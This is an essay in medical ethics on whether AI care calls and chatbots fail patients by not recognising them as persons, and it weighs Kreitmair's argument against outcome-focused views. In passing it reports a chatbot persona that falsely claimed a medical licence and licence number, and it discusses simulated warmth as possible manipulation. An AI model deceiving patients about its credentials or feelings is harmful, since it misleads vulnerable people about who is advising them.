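# Is care from a system that cannot recognise a person morally deficient, even when outcomes are good?

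## What does it mean to be recognised as a person?

Chatbots, telephone agents and robots now remind patients to take their tablets, answer questions about symptoms and keep older people company. Philosophers and care researchers disagree about whether such care can be fully good, even when it works, if the machine does not acknowledge the patient as a person. The disagreement centres on recognition, which has a narrower meaning in philosophy than in everyday speech.

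Suppose a 71-year-old woman goes home after a week in hospital for heart failure. Three days later, an AI system phones her. It greets her by name, asks about her weight, breathing and ankles, finds out that she has been taking one tablet at the wrong time of day, and explains which symptoms mean she should go back to hospital. The voice is friendly and the advice is correct. She follows it and recovers well.

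Parts of this case already exist. Nurses and cardiologists make most follow-up calls of this kind. *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies*, a review, cites a randomised trial in which patients who received weekly calls for 30 days after discharge had a 44% lower readmission rate. AI systems have begun to do some of this work. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised feasibility trial of AI calls to people who had left hospital with an irregular heart rhythm. A US government agency is funding a heart failure system that uses a language model to talk with patients and a separate rule-based program to make the clinical decisions, according to *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026). *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more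 to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that Amazon's telephone agents for clinics can now handle routine calls about appointments and prescriptions on their own.

### Identifying someone and recognising someone

The system in the example has established whom it called by matching a telephone number and a date of birth to a medical record. Philosophers call this identification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* distinguishes it from recognition proper, because one can identify a thing as what it is without affirming it, whereas recognition includes a positive evaluation and often an obligation to act on it.

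The German philosopher Axel Honneth, whose work shapes much of the current discussion, asked what one must add to perceiving a person in order to recognise them, a question Jardine takes up in a paper on Honneth's idea of social visibility. *Chronic pain patients' need for recognition and their current struggle* (Koesling and Bozzaro, 2021) quotes Honneth's answer, which is an expressive act that gives the perception "the positive meaning of an affirmation". Recognition also has a practical side, because respecting a person requires seeing that they are a person, understanding what limits this places on one's own conduct, and keeping to those limits. Recognition therefore means taking another being as a subject whose reasons and standing count, and treating that being accordingly.

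Suppose the woman says she would like to stop one of her tablets because it makes her too dizzy to mind her grandson. Someone who recognises her treats this as a reason, and as *her* reason, that counts in deciding what to do, even if they end up advising her to keep taking the tablet. A capable language model will also mention the grandson, and may reply more tactfully than a tired nurse. But if the model is not a subject, its reply is as-if recognition, meaning words or behaviour that resemble recognition but come from something that does not regard anyone as anything. The example assumes that the caller is not a subject, but leaves open whether this is true of all machines.

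A system can identify a person's needs in detail without recognising them as a person. In *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*, Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019) imagine a care-home robot that never forgets that one resident needs an inhaler in the evenings and another drinks only from a glass. It would have no favourites and no reason to avoid a bad-tempered resident. Human staff, short of time, often give everyone the same treatment on the same schedule. Laitinen and colleagues count that as misrecognition, meaning treatment by someone capable of recognition that denies or distorts a person's standing. A machine with good records may therefore spare people a slight that hurried humans routinely commit. But record-keeping alone cannot give people the experience of mattering to somebody as an irreplaceable individual, which Laitinen and colleagues treat as a distinct human need.

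Theorists also disagree about who or what can be recognised. On a narrow reading, recognition holds only between beings who can each grasp that the other is free and equal and that this binds them both. On a wide reading, it means adequate regard for anything of value, including animals and inanimate nature, even if the thing regarded cannot notice. The wide reading includes infants and others who cannot respond in kind, but it expands only the range of those who can receive recognition, and both readings still require a subject to give it.

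### Love, respect and esteem

Honneth (1995), in *Patterns of Intersubjective Recognition*, divides recognition into three forms and ties each to a way of relating to oneself.

In Honneth's scheme, love includes friendship and the bond between parent and child as well as romance. People who love each other confirm each other as creatures with needs. Honneth draws on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who held that when a mother's care outlasts her child's rages and her own absences, the child comes to trust that its needs will be met, and so learns to be alone without anxiety. The result is basic self-confidence, which means trusting one's own needs and feelings enough to voice them. An example of love at a bedside is a daughter who can tell from the way her mother says "I'm fine" that she is frightened. Staff can offer something similar. *Recognition in interaction*, which adapts Honneth's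 scheme to the study of conversation, pairs love with care and defines both as recognition of *which* unique person someone is.

Honneth also insists that nobody can choose to love someone, which limits what a critic of machine care can demand. If the call to the heart patient is deficient because nobody on the line loves her, then nearly every hospital follow-up call is deficient for the same reason.

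We respect persons for the capacity they all share to judge for themselves what they ought to do, and this respect does not come in degrees. Honneth finds its modern form in equal legal rights. A person who holds rights can claim good treatment as her due, which supports her self-respect. Honneth illustrates this with Nowheresville, a society imagined by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. People there are kind and dutiful and live at least as well as people in societies with rights, but nobody has any rights. Feinberg thinks something is missing, and Honneth identifies it as the chance to develop self-respect.

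Nowheresville resembles the heart patient's case in that welfare is stipulated to be high and there are still grounds for complaint, but it carries less weight than the resemblance suggests. Honneth concedes that, at this stage of his argument, the link between rights and self-respect is a conceptual claim without empirical support. He also concedes that self-respect is hard to observe except where people visibly suffer from lacking it, and his evidence is what the US civil rights movement wrote about shame. The patient, moreover, does have rights. If she can refuse the call, complain about it or insist on speaking to a doctor, her position differs from that of Feinberg's citizens in the respect that mattered, because they have no rights to claim.

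At a bedside, respect means asking before examining, accepting a refusal, and believing what patients report. Bornemann-Cimenti (2026), in *Inaudible and invisible*, argues that a clinician who disbelieves a patient's account of pain thereby refuses to recognise the patient as someone who is suffering, because pain is private and others can acknowledge it only by accepting the patient's report. On this account, disbelief withholds esteem as well as respect, and it erodes the patient's self-confidence.

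Esteem responds to what sets a person apart, the traits and abilities that a community values. It comes in degrees, and people disagree about how to measure it. Honneth calls a society in which everyone has a chance of esteem one of solidarity, and the self-relation it supports is self-esteem. A nurse shows esteem by asking a retired electrician how he rigged up the alarm on his pill box, or by treating his efforts to get well as an achievement. Patients with chronic pain are often looked down on instead. Koesling and Bozzaro describe people whom others take for malingerers or freeloaders because their condition is not visible. Some attempts to provide esteem use machines. Alice, a robot in the form of a girl, asks older people for small favours, such as opening a window, so that they can feel useful. Laitinen and colleagues worry that this feeling may rest on deception.

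Honneth's theory is largely about how people develop a secure sense of themselves, and how abuse, exclusion and insult can wreck it. It does not predict that one courteous telephone call will injure a woman whom others have recognised all her life. It is more relevant to a patient who receives only such calls.

### Two senses of dignity

People who object to machine care often say that it offends against dignity. Laitinen and colleagues distinguish two senses of the word. Dignity as status is the equal moral standing that every person has. No treatment can remove it, and even slaves and mass murderers keep it. Realised dignity is the degree to which a person's treatment, self-respect and living conditions match that standing, so it can rise and fall. When relatives say that a patient lost her dignity on a trolley in a corridor, they mean realised dignity. Leaving her there was an affront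 because it fell short of the moral standing she still had.

So neither an AI call nor a rude nurse can take away the heart patient's dignity as status. But the AI call may still realise her dignity less fully than a human call would. Laitinen and colleagues think machines can clearly help with some parts of realised dignity, as when a walking aid lets a care-home resident reach the bathroom alone. They say it is more controversial whether an exchange with a machine can itself be part of someone's realised dignity, as an exchange with a considerate person can.

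Leaving the woman alone would violate no boundary, but on their account dignity also grounds duties to help, and merely leaving people alone is typically an affront to it. Human help has drawbacks too. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick*, a paper on robots in the care of older people, considers perceived dignity, which changes with how others treat a person. It argues that people will usually prefer a robot's help to a human's with the daily activities they do alone to preserve their dignity. Perceived dignity is only part of the matter, since a person can feel dignified while getting less than she is owed. Still, the example shows that adding a human being does not always raise realised dignity.

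### Empathy is something else

Recognition and empathy are different, but they are easy to confuse, partly because good carers tend to have both. Laitinen and colleagues describe empathy as the skill of imagining what it would be like to be in another person's position. They connect it with an older contrast between taking care *of* people, which includes bathing, feeding and giving medicine, and caring *about* them. Machines may be able to do much of the work of taking care of people. Laitinen and colleagues argue that caring about someone requires empathy, which they expect robots to lack for the foreseeable future.

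Empathy in this sense and recognition can each occur without the other. A swindler may imagine a widow's loneliness very accurately and use it to empty her bank account. He empathises with her but grossly fails to recognise her as a person. A doctor who has never had serious pain, and cannot imagine it, can still recognise a patient by believing them and letting what they say shape the treatment. Honneth's view of respect leaves room for this doctor, since he describes respect as a cognitive achievement that does not depend on liking or affection.

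Empathy and recognition are still connected. Some philosophers hold that people must respond to one another emotionally before they can take up one another's perspectives. On this view, empathy comes before recognition in a child's development and perhaps underlies it throughout life. Love, one of Honneth's three forms of recognition, is also hard to imagine without empathy. But evidence that a machine sounds empathetic, or even predicts feelings well, does not settle whether it recognises anyone.

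### What "morally deficient" could mean

Many people will think recognition doesn't matter if the patient is well. On the outcome-focused view, care is good to the extent that it makes the recipient's life go better, and who or what provides it matters only through its effects. A human voice would have been better for the woman only if it had improved her life, for example by calming her more or keeping her taking the tablets longer. Recognition could still matter on this view, because some theories of well-being allow that a life can go better through things the person neither notices nor wants. But the burden of proof is on anyone who says that a happy, healthy patient has missed out on something. The bioethicist Karola Kreitmair accepts something like that burden, arguing from Hegel that good care requires recognition by another subject.

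"This care is morally deficient" can mean three things, which differ greatly in strength, and anyone answering the charge needs to separate them first.

The mildest claim is that the care *lacks a good*, meaning that something worth having is absent. The same is true of a competent consultation with a locum who will never see the patient again. Such consultations are common, and nobody need object to them.

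A stronger claim is that the care *falls below an acceptable standard*. Whether it does depends partly on what other human contact the person has. Laitinen and colleagues write that robot-based care on its own amounts to neglect because it leaves the need for human contact unmet, but that this may not be a central concern where people have ample contact elsewhere. A telephone call that is acceptable for a woman who lives with a large family could therefore be unacceptable for a woman who has no other conversation that week.

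The strongest claim is that *someone acts wrongly by offering such care*. This requires an agent to blame, and the machine is a poor candidate. Laitinen and colleagues point out that a falling tree can do damage without disrespecting anybody. They distinguish the duties of moral agents from norms about how things ought to be. A clock ought to keep time, but a slow clock has not neglected a duty. Likewise, a care robot ought to support the people it serves. If it fails to and is not a moral agent, responsibility falls on those who made, sold, bought or regulated it, though nobody has yet worked out how to divide that responsibility among them.

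One of these claims can be true when another is false. On a ward with one nurse for sixty patients after an earthquake, care falls below any decent standard, but the nurse does nothing wrong. A hospital that lets the heart patient believe its AI caller is a nurse may wrong her even if the call meets every clinical standard. Showing that care is unacceptable because it lacks some good requires an argument about what patients are owed. Showing that the hospital also did wrong requires facts about what else it could have offered and what the patient knew and agreed to.

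## Why would good care require recognition by another subject?

Kreitmair makes the most direct argument that clinics owe patients recognition. She bases it on a few pages of *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807) by the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Hegel was explaining how anyone becomes a self, which is a very different question from what a patient is owed in a telephone call about tablets. The work of the American philosopher Stephen Darwall, whom Kreitmair does not discuss, partly connects the two questions.

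### The lord and the bondsman

Hegel imagines a meeting between two self-conscious beings. Each is certain of its own independence, but only the other can confirm it. They fight, because risking one's life shows that one is more than a living body. If either dies, the survivor is left with no one to acknowledge it. Otherwise one gives in for fear of death and becomes the bondsman, and the other becomes the lord.

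The lord now has someone who defers to him and works for him, yet Hegel thinks he has failed. He wanted an independent being to confirm his independence, and he has made the only candidate dependent. Even the bondsman's deference is really the lord's own act, because the bondsman does what the lord wills. Hegel calls this recognition "one-sided and unequal". (The bondsman comes out of it rather better, since by shaping things through his work he finds that he has a mind of his own.)

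Praise can fail in the same way. Suppose a restaurant owner sacks any cook who criticises the soup. She can't learn from the cooks' compliments whether the soup is good, but she could find out with an anonymous survey. If she wants the cooks' respect, a survey won't help, because respect is worth having only from people who could have refused it. In Kreitmair's own example, if she dangled someone off a skyscraper until they declared her an equal, they would have said the words without recognising her as one.

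Kreitmair likens the chatbot to Hegel's bondsman and the patient to the lord, who seeks recognition from what he treats as an object. The comparison is imperfect because the bondsman is a person who could recognise the lord if the lord freed him, but if a chatbot is not a subject, there is no one to free. Hegel's claim also concerns what it takes to become a self, so, like Honneth's theory, it applies more to a life without recognition than to one conversation.

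### Answering to someone else's authority

Darwall's account applies to single encounters. The central example in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall, 2007) is a man who has stepped on someone's foot. The victim might wince, and the man might move because he feels sympathy and sees the pain as a bad thing. He would have this reason even if the victim had not addressed him, and so would anyone else able to end the pain. Or the victim might tell him to get off. If he accepts this as a valid demand, he accepts that the victim has the authority to make it and may complain if he stays where he is. Darwall calls the reason he then has second-personal, because it depends on relations of authority and accountability between people. He describes such reasons as "authority- rather than outcome-regarding" (quoted in *the second person standpoint*, a review of his book on the subject in Notre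 Dame Philosophical Reviews).

Darwall then imagines someone who never steps on anybody's foot and treats the rule against it as the strongest of reasons, but denies that anyone has the authority to demand this of him. Darwall thinks he respects the rule but not other people.

An AI caller that hangs up whenever a patient asks it to is in a similar position. Unless the system can accept that she has authority over it, her request only triggers a response, as a wince or the press of a button might. A nurse, who can accept that authority, would owe her an explanation for ignoring the same request.

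Darwall once held a less demanding view. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) summarises his 1977 account of respect as a disposition to give some feature of a thing its proper weight in deliberation and to act accordingly, so a boxer can respect an opponent's left hook. Darwall later objected that a person could meet this description without standing in any relation to the one respected. A machine that reliably gave weight to a patient's being a person would come much closer to the earlier kind of respect than to the later kind, provided that what it does counts as deliberating.

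The later view also gives Darwall a case against judging care by outcomes alone. In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall (2006) imagines a middle-aged woman who moves back in with her parents. They urge her, over her protests, to eat her broccoli. Suppose they have considered everything, including how much it benefits her to make her own choices, and concluded that she will still be better off eating it. Darwall thinks they are almost certainly mistaken, but that their urging would still be objectionable if they were right, because it fails to recognise her authority to decide what she eats.

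A defender of the outcome-focused view can reply that the example is persuasive because real parents usually get this wrong and sour the relationship as well. That may explain some of the reaction, but probably not all of it, since most people would resent the nagging even after a blood test proved the parents right.

### Kreitmair's argument

Kreitmair (2025), in *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, contrasts two conversations, the first of which she invented. Mrs Miller, who is 63, has had chest pains, breathlessness and two fainting spells, and her cardiologist, Dr Baker, wants to test her heart the next day. Mrs Miller says she can't be ill now, because her son has just had a baby and she is the only family he has left since her husband died. She is due to fly to California in the morning and asks whether the test could wait a few weeks. Dr Baker asks about the son and says she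 is sorry about the husband, but advises against waiting. On Kreitmair's reading, Mrs Miller wants the doctor to see her reasons and give them weight, and Dr Baker does so even though she doesn't agree to the delay.

The second conversation comes from a promotional video by Hippocratic AI, a company that offers AI "nurses" for less than nine dollars an hour. Its system Linda phones Albert Wu, a 74-year-old patient (played by an actor) who has just left hospital after his heart failure worsened. Linda introduces itself as his "AI chronic care manager", says it is relieved that he is home, and asks what he is excited about doing. He mentions the Oscars, his grandchildren and his dog. Linda asks how many grandchildren he has and what breed the dog is, calls the answer wonderful, and turns to his medication. Captions label the steps, including "Builds rapport with patient" and "Expresses empathy".

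Hippocratic AI also reported a survey in which nurses and physicians rated Linda above human nurses, most of all at getting to know patients as persons. Kreitmair points out that the respondents had apparently only watched the video, although they were asked whether they felt Linda cared about them. Linda offers as-if recognition; in Kreitmair's words, it "expresses empathy as much as a refrigerator expresses remorse."

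The two conversations are not a fair comparison of what doctors and machines say, partly because Kreitmair wrote Dr Baker's lines. Mrs Miller's family also matters to a decision she has to make, whereas nothing in Albert's call depends on his dog. A nurse with a script could ask about the dog just as emptily, and a better system would ask whether Albert's tablets leave him too tired for the grandchildren. But Kreitmair would raise the same objection to a flawless conversation, because her complaint is that the patient is not talking to another subject.

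Her argument can be set out like this:

1. A good clinical encounter requires trust, care, honesty and respect for the patient's autonomy.
2. These presuppose mutual recognition between patient and clinician.
3. Patients are therefore justified in expecting recognition in most clinical encounters.
4. AI chatbots cannot give it.
5. So most clinical encounters between patients and AI chatbots are not good, which makes them inadequate.

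The word "most" leaves room for exchanges such as booking an appointment, where Kreitmair thinks nobody is entitled to expect recognition. She uses "inadequate" in a strong sense, saying that an encounter which falls short of good is unacceptable as standard care. She presents this as a clarification, but it is a further premise. Most health services would accept a consultation with a brusque but competent locum, even though it is not a good encounter by her criteria. Without that premise, the argument shows at most that calls like Linda's lack something of value.

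Premise 4 rests on Kreitmair's claim that recognition must be voluntary, conscious and mutual. *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a paper on AI in teaching and research, concedes that recognition by AI in Hegel's sense is "oxymoronic" and suggests a separate category of "nonconscious recognition". This would do little to weaken Kreitmair's argument, since she could accept the new category and still say that patients need the original kind of recognition.

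### Do honesty and informed choice depend on recognition?

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Kreitmair, but work on neighbouring questions bears on her premises, above all on the second.

Premise 2 is ambiguous, because "honesty", "trust" and the rest each have a demanding sense and a modest one. In the demanding sense, only someone who could have lied to a patient can be honest with her. Premise 2 is then close to true by definition, but premise 1 becomes doubtful, because it is not obvious that every good encounter needs this kind of honesty as well as accurate information. In the modest sense, honesty means only that nobody misleads the patient, which makes premise 1 obvious, but premise 2 then looks false. The same problem arises with trust, which may mean confidence in someone's good will or only well-founded reliance.

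Almotahari gives an argument for the demanding sense, though the paper is about language, not medicine. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners, which is a form of respect. Respect within a joint undertaking calls for respect in return, since anyone who accepts it without returning it is free riding. Almotahari argues that we owe current language models no such respect, so they cannot be showing it to us. They therefore do not assert anything, in the sense of giving someone their word. They may be more like reliable clocks, which people can use to tell the time even though the clocks don't inform anyone.

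Even if that is right, the patient with the mistimed tablet still learns of her mistake, just as she learns her temperature from a thermometer, whose lack of honesty is not a defect. Almotahari shows that the machine is not a certain kind of speaker, but this doesn't settle whether a patient needs that kind of speaker to learn when to take a tablet. For that purpose, she seems to need only a reliable one.

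Misleading patients is plainly wrong, and no theory of recognition is needed to explain why. ICT&Health's *The psychology of trust in health chatbots* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued the company behind Character.AI in May 2026. According to state investigators, the chatbot persona "Emilie" claimed a medical degree and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave a made-up licence number. Linda at least discloses that it is an AI. It also says it is relieved, which is false if it feels nothing, but its makers could correct this by deleting the sentence.

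Requiring recognition to be mutual raises a separate problem. An angry man in an emergency department may treat his doctor only as a source of painkillers. He does not recognise her as a person, but she can still tell him the truth and accept his refusal of a scan. Honesty and respect for autonomy therefore require, at most, that the clinician recognise the patient. Kreitmair could drop the word "mutual" from premise 2 and lose little that matters to patients, although the argument would then rely less on Hegel and more on Darwall.

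Informed choice is easier to test, because researchers have measured parts of it. A decision aid, such as a booklet or a web page, explains a medical decision, gives evidence about the options and helps people work out what matters to them, all without recognising them. The review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) compared such aids with usual care in 209 studies covering 107,698 people (Jenkins, *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review*). People who used the aids knew more, judged risks more accurately and made choices that fitted their values better. Most of them presumably had a clinician to talk to as well, so the review does not show that a booklet alone would be enough for informed consent.

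Several groups have tried using language models in the consent process. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial with patients facing coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who put their questions to GPT-3.0 understood the risks better than those who went through the usual consent process with a physician, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. In another study, laypeople and medical staff, rather than patients, went through a simulated consultation with GPT-4. Afterwards, 71% felt sufficiently informed, but only 57% felt respected.

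*Is Consent-GPT valid?* surveyed public attitudes to AI-supported consent to surgery. It found that 87.6% of respondents judged such consent valid, yet 35.5% disagreed that it was satisfactory, compared with 2.3% when a junior doctor obtained the consent. People seem to think that a machine can inform them well enough for their agreement to count, but that the process still lacks something. The survey does not establish that the missing thing is recognition. The dissatisfaction could come from unfamiliarity, or from doubt about whom to blame for an error.

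Human consent-taking is also imperfect. Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) note in *Consent-GPT* that the junior staff who often do it commonly lack the time and knowledge to support a patient's decision properly. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* presents language models as "epistemic scaffolding", support that helps people apply their own values to complicated choices, like the help a house buyer gets from relatives and a lawyer before signing.

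So understanding does not require recognition, and premise 2 is false of that part of informed choice. The premise is more plausible for respect for autonomy in Darwall's sense. When a patient says no, someone must be obliged to stop, and must owe her an answer if they don't. A machine does not meet that requirement by informing her, even perfectly, but the hospital that runs the machine might meet it.

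### What may patients expect of a machine?

To expect something can mean to predict it or to be entitled to it. Darwall draws this distinction in the 3:16 AM interview *from the second person*, where he says that by agreeing to be interviewed he gave the interviewer standing to expect answers, not merely to predict them. Kreitmair's premise 3 concerns entitlement. She claims that patients who expect recognition are justified in expecting it, not that every patient does.

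Her evidence is that medical ethics came to reject treating patients as objects and to favour shared decisions. That history concerns only clinicians, and it shows that Mrs Miller is entitled to expect Dr Baker to listen. Nobody is entitled to expect that of a blood pressure cuff, and Albert Wu learns that he is talking to an AI as soon as he has confirmed his name.

Disclosure changes what Albert will predict, but a hospital cannot reduce what it owes people just by announcing that it will provide less. A sign saying that no doctor is on duty would not excuse an emergency department for having none. If patients are entitled to recognition after a frightening week in hospital, they are still entitled to it when a machine makes the call, and their complaint is against the hospital.

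That complaint depends on what else the hospital provides. Kreitmair assesses encounters one at a time, but it seems more natural to ask whether a patient's care as a whole includes people who listen. Linda calls on behalf of Dr Brown, and if Albert sees Dr Brown two days later, it is hard to say what he lacked in the meantime. Kreitmair allows chatbots to answer factual questions without showing feeling, as long as they supplement clinicians. A medication check sounds factual enough, but the nature of the calls can change. A patient who was satisfied with Monday's call may say on Thursday that she is afraid to sleep, and from then on the call is far more like Mrs Miller's appointment than a booking.

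Wagner's *Why care resists coding* (2026) reaches a narrower conclusion without relying on mutual recognition. Wagner holds that care requires answerability, meaning that someone can be held responsible for how a patient's needs were understood and met. One example is an automated check-in after discharge that asks about pain and fever. It may well catch warning signs, but it lacks a professional who can interpret an ambiguous reply, notice what the patient leaves out, and take responsibility for getting it wrong. Wagner accepts that AI support may be defensible and valuable where clinicians keep that responsibility. Wagner's conclusion is easier to defend than Kreitmair's because it does not require the angry man in the emergency department to recognise anyone.

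Wagner also worries that routine automation will lower people's expectations until following the procedure correctly passes for care. If so, patients' actual expectations are poor evidence of what they are entitled to, since a hospital could lower those expectations by disappointing patients for long enough. Kreitmair therefore needs another ground for the entitlement, and she offers premise 2.

### Why developers make machines sound warm

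Kreitmair also supports the entitlement to recognition by arguing that developers give chatbots names, faces and friendly questions because they realise that patients are justified in expecting it. Since chatbots cannot provide recognition, she compares supplying them to giving a potted plant a photograph of a sunny lake.

The developers' behaviour has a simpler explanation. They may have found that warmth keeps patients on the line or helps sell the product to hospitals, just as a supermarket pipes the smell of fresh bread through its aisles because customers like it and buy more. Doing so doesn't mean the supermarket accepts a duty to provide bread. The plant comparison also assumes what Kreitmair has to prove. We know that plants die without light, but whether patients fare worse without recognition is the point in dispute.

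*In praise of empathic AI* cites some evidence that people benefit from expressions of empathy even when they believe them to be simulated, much as viewers become absorbed in a television character. If that is right, warmth is like a pleasant waiting room. A clinic has good reason to provide one, but a patient who gets a drab one can't complain that the clinic has failed to respect her standing as a person.

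Someone can object to imitated warmth without claiming that anyone is entitled to real warmth. In *AI and emotion*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) describes a pill that produces the warm glow of having done a good deed. Pruss thinks taking it is wrong even for someone who knows they have done no such deed, because some feelings matter too much morally to counterfeit. Pruss generalises this to a rule against deliberately causing morally important emotions, in oneself or others, where they do not fit the situation. Feeling cared for by something that does not care looks like such a case, and telling the person that it does not care would not excuse it. The rule seems too strict as it stands, because a lonely man who takes comfort from an old recording of his late wife's voice is not obviously doing anything wrong.

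Kreitmair advises removing the avatars, the personalities and the talk of dogs from the design. *Promoting xenomorphic patient-facing AIs* makes a similar case against human-like medical AI. A clinic could follow this advice for the sake of honesty, whatever its view on recognition.

### What could missing recognition damage?

If nothing can take away a person's dignity as status, any damage must be to something else, possibly their sense of self. For *Automating Misrecognition*, researchers spoke to disabled and non-disabled people about automated systems. Participants described a need for another human to see or hear them as a particular person, and doubted that an algorithm could meet it. The paper links such recognition to self-confidence and self-esteem, and to people's opportunities, which depend partly on what others know and believe about them. These accounts describe what people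 feel they need, but they do not show that automated calls about medication lowered anyone's self-esteem.

Darwall's account points to a more immediate loss. He counts the authority to make demands as part of a person's dignity. People keep that authority when they talk to a machine, but a demand needs someone who can take it up. A patient might tell an AI caller that her new tablets are making her life miserable, and the system might file the remark where no clinician will read it. She still has the authority to make demands but cannot use it, so her realised dignity is lower even if the tablets are working. This damage is comparatively easy to check for, by finding out who reads the transcript and what they must do about it.

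A person may also be wronged without being harmed. The woman whose parents nag her about broccoli might be healthier because of it and still have a legitimate complaint. Her complaint is against two people who could have respected her but did not. A machine that is not a subject cannot disrespect anyone, so a patient with this kind of complaint has to direct it at the people who decided that an automated call was enough.

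## Can a machine, or the people behind it, recognise a patient?

If a machine cannot recognise a patient, the people who decide that an automated call is enough might be able to do so instead. Some philosophers think a machine could recognise a patient itself, but Kreitmair argues that recognition requires voluntariness, a capacity for consciousness, and mutuality, and that chatbots meet none of these conditions.

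### Kindness as part of the job

Kreitmair holds that recognition must be given freely. A person can choose whether to engage with someone and what to say to them. Linda, the AI nurse that asked Albert Wu about his dog, has no such control, because its sentences come from a statistical process that imitates human speech by stringing together fragments of text. Kreitmair ranks these sentences below the compliments of a person she imagines dangling from a skyscraper, presumably because that person could still have refused.

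But hospitals also train and pay nurses to be kind. They may script difficult conversations, survey patients about the staff's manners and discipline anyone who is rude, so a nurse who dislikes Albert will probably still ask about his dog.

Kreitmair could answer that an employer pays only for conduct. The contract requires the nurse to be polite, but it cannot make her take Albert's reasons seriously, and she is free to leave the job. This is a fair answer, but it weakens the condition, because the nurse no longer has to choose kindness afresh with each patient as long as her attention to the patient is her own and goes beyond compliance.

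Kreitmair's remarks on counselling need this weaker version too. She says a counsellor's acceptance of a client means something only because the counsellor could have disapproved. Yet counsellors learn to offer "unconditional positive regard" to every client, and one who accepted only the clients she liked would be bad at her job. A good counsellor's acceptance more likely matters because she has understood what the client told her and is capable of judging him for it.

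A nurse's words have causes, including her upbringing and training, so the fact that a chatbot's words have causes does not show that it didn't choose them. Language models also turn down some requests and change their replies when people object. To deny that a chatbot chooses its reply, Kreitmair has to say that there is nobody there to choose it, so her first condition depends on her second.

### Consciousness

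On Kreitmair's account, recognising someone requires imagining being in their place, but not sharing their feelings. A professor can imagine being in a heartbroken student's place, and give them more time for an essay, without feeling heartbroken too. Kreitmair thinks that such imagining is generally conscious. She allows that people may sometimes imagine things unconsciously, but only because they have first done so consciously. A system that has never been conscious therefore could not imagine anything, and so could not recognise anyone.

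The evidence for this comes from human beings, who are already conscious. People also learn chess by thinking consciously about moves, yet chess programs beat them without, as far as anyone can tell, any conscious thought. Kreitmair could reply that a good chess move is good whatever produced it, whereas recognising someone depends partly on how one regards them. That is plausible, but it makes imagination irrelevant, so the claim that recognition needs a conscious subject would have to be defended without it.

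Whether a machine could be conscious is still in dispute in 2026. Some theories hold that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so a computer could in principle have it. Others tie it to living bodies and their need to stay alive. There is no agreed test, and a chatbot's reports about itself are poor evidence because it learned to talk from text that conscious people wrote. Kreitmair calls it implausible that AI is or will become conscious, but relies on the safer claim that no chatbot in use when she wrote, in 2025, was capable of it. Later work in medical ethics tends to assume that AI is not conscious. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, state in passing that AI lacks the consciousness that moral agency requires. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, says much the same and adds that machines lack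 bodies and vulnerability.

If a future system were conscious, it might also meet Kreitmair's other conditions, since its replies could be its own choices and a patient who abused it could wrong it. The hospital would also have to ask what it owed a conscious worker that it hired for nine dollars an hour and that could not resign. Consciousness would still not guarantee recognition. A receptionist can say "take care" while thinking about lunch, and the system's experiences might likewise have nothing to do with the patient.

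### Mutuality and adequate regard

Kreitmair's third condition is that both parties recognise each other. A patient who shouted abuse at a nurse would wrong her, but one who shouted at Linda would wrong nobody. Linda therefore has no standing for the patient to recognise, so on Kreitmair's view neither side gets recognition.

The Finnish philosopher Arto Laitinen rejects this condition and defends the wide reading of recognition as "adequate regard", which the recipient need not return. Kreitmair mentions the proposal in a note and doubts that chatbots could provide even this much. She gives no reason there, but the obvious one is that regard still requires someone who has it. When a gardener puts a fence round an old oak, the fence protects the tree, but only the gardener has regard for it.

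So Kreitmair could drop the requirement that recognition be mutual and still deny that chatbots recognise patients. Her case would then rest on the claim that nobody is there to recognise the patient.

### Can a machine empathise?

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) similarly argue, in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both", however much computers improve. They distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, from emotional empathy, which is resonating with that feeling. AI may become very good at cognitive empathy, but they point out that psychopaths are very good at it too, and that it can be used to manipulate people as well as to help them.

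Montemayor and colleagues draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that emotional empathy is impossible for AI. A man with a headache says "my head aches" without checking his own behaviour for evidence. They conclude that people do not understand each other's feelings by noticing an expression, recalling what they felt when they wore it themselves, and inferring that the other person feels the same. A doctor with a frightened patient finds herself moved, and this guides her as she imagines what the diagnosis means to him. They say AI systems can only make the inference. To distinguish their argument from the puzzle of machine consciousness, they add that empathising does not require experiences of any particular quality, but this fits poorly with their emphasis on being moved.

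They also consider whether an imitation of empathy might be good enough if it led to the same help. They answer that a system with no intention of helping could attend to the right things only by accident. This is hard to accept, because a smoke alarm has no intentions either, yet it goes off in a fire because engineers designed and tested it to do so. Likewise, a check-in system designed to pick up fear in a patient's voice could do so reliably without any concern for the patient.

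Their clinical evidence has a similar gap. They cite studies in which patients told doctors more, followed treatment more closely and coped better with a cancer diagnosis when they sensed the doctor empathising with them at that moment. But these findings concern what patients perceived, and a convincing imitation might produce the same perception.

Montemayor and colleagues think that imitating feeling would be manipulative, since it triggers responses that evolved for dealing with other feeling creatures. If so, the complaint is against the people who use the imitation. Unlike a psychopath, who manipulates others for his own ends, a chatbot may have no ends of its own, but it can serve a company that wants patients to keep talking to it.

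Health care often uses a less demanding definition of empathy than Montemayor and colleagues do. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the plan for a review of existing research, notes that medicine usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. An AI system could plausibly meet this definition. *In praise of empathic AI* avoids the issue by using the term "expressions of empathy" and examining when they help or harm.

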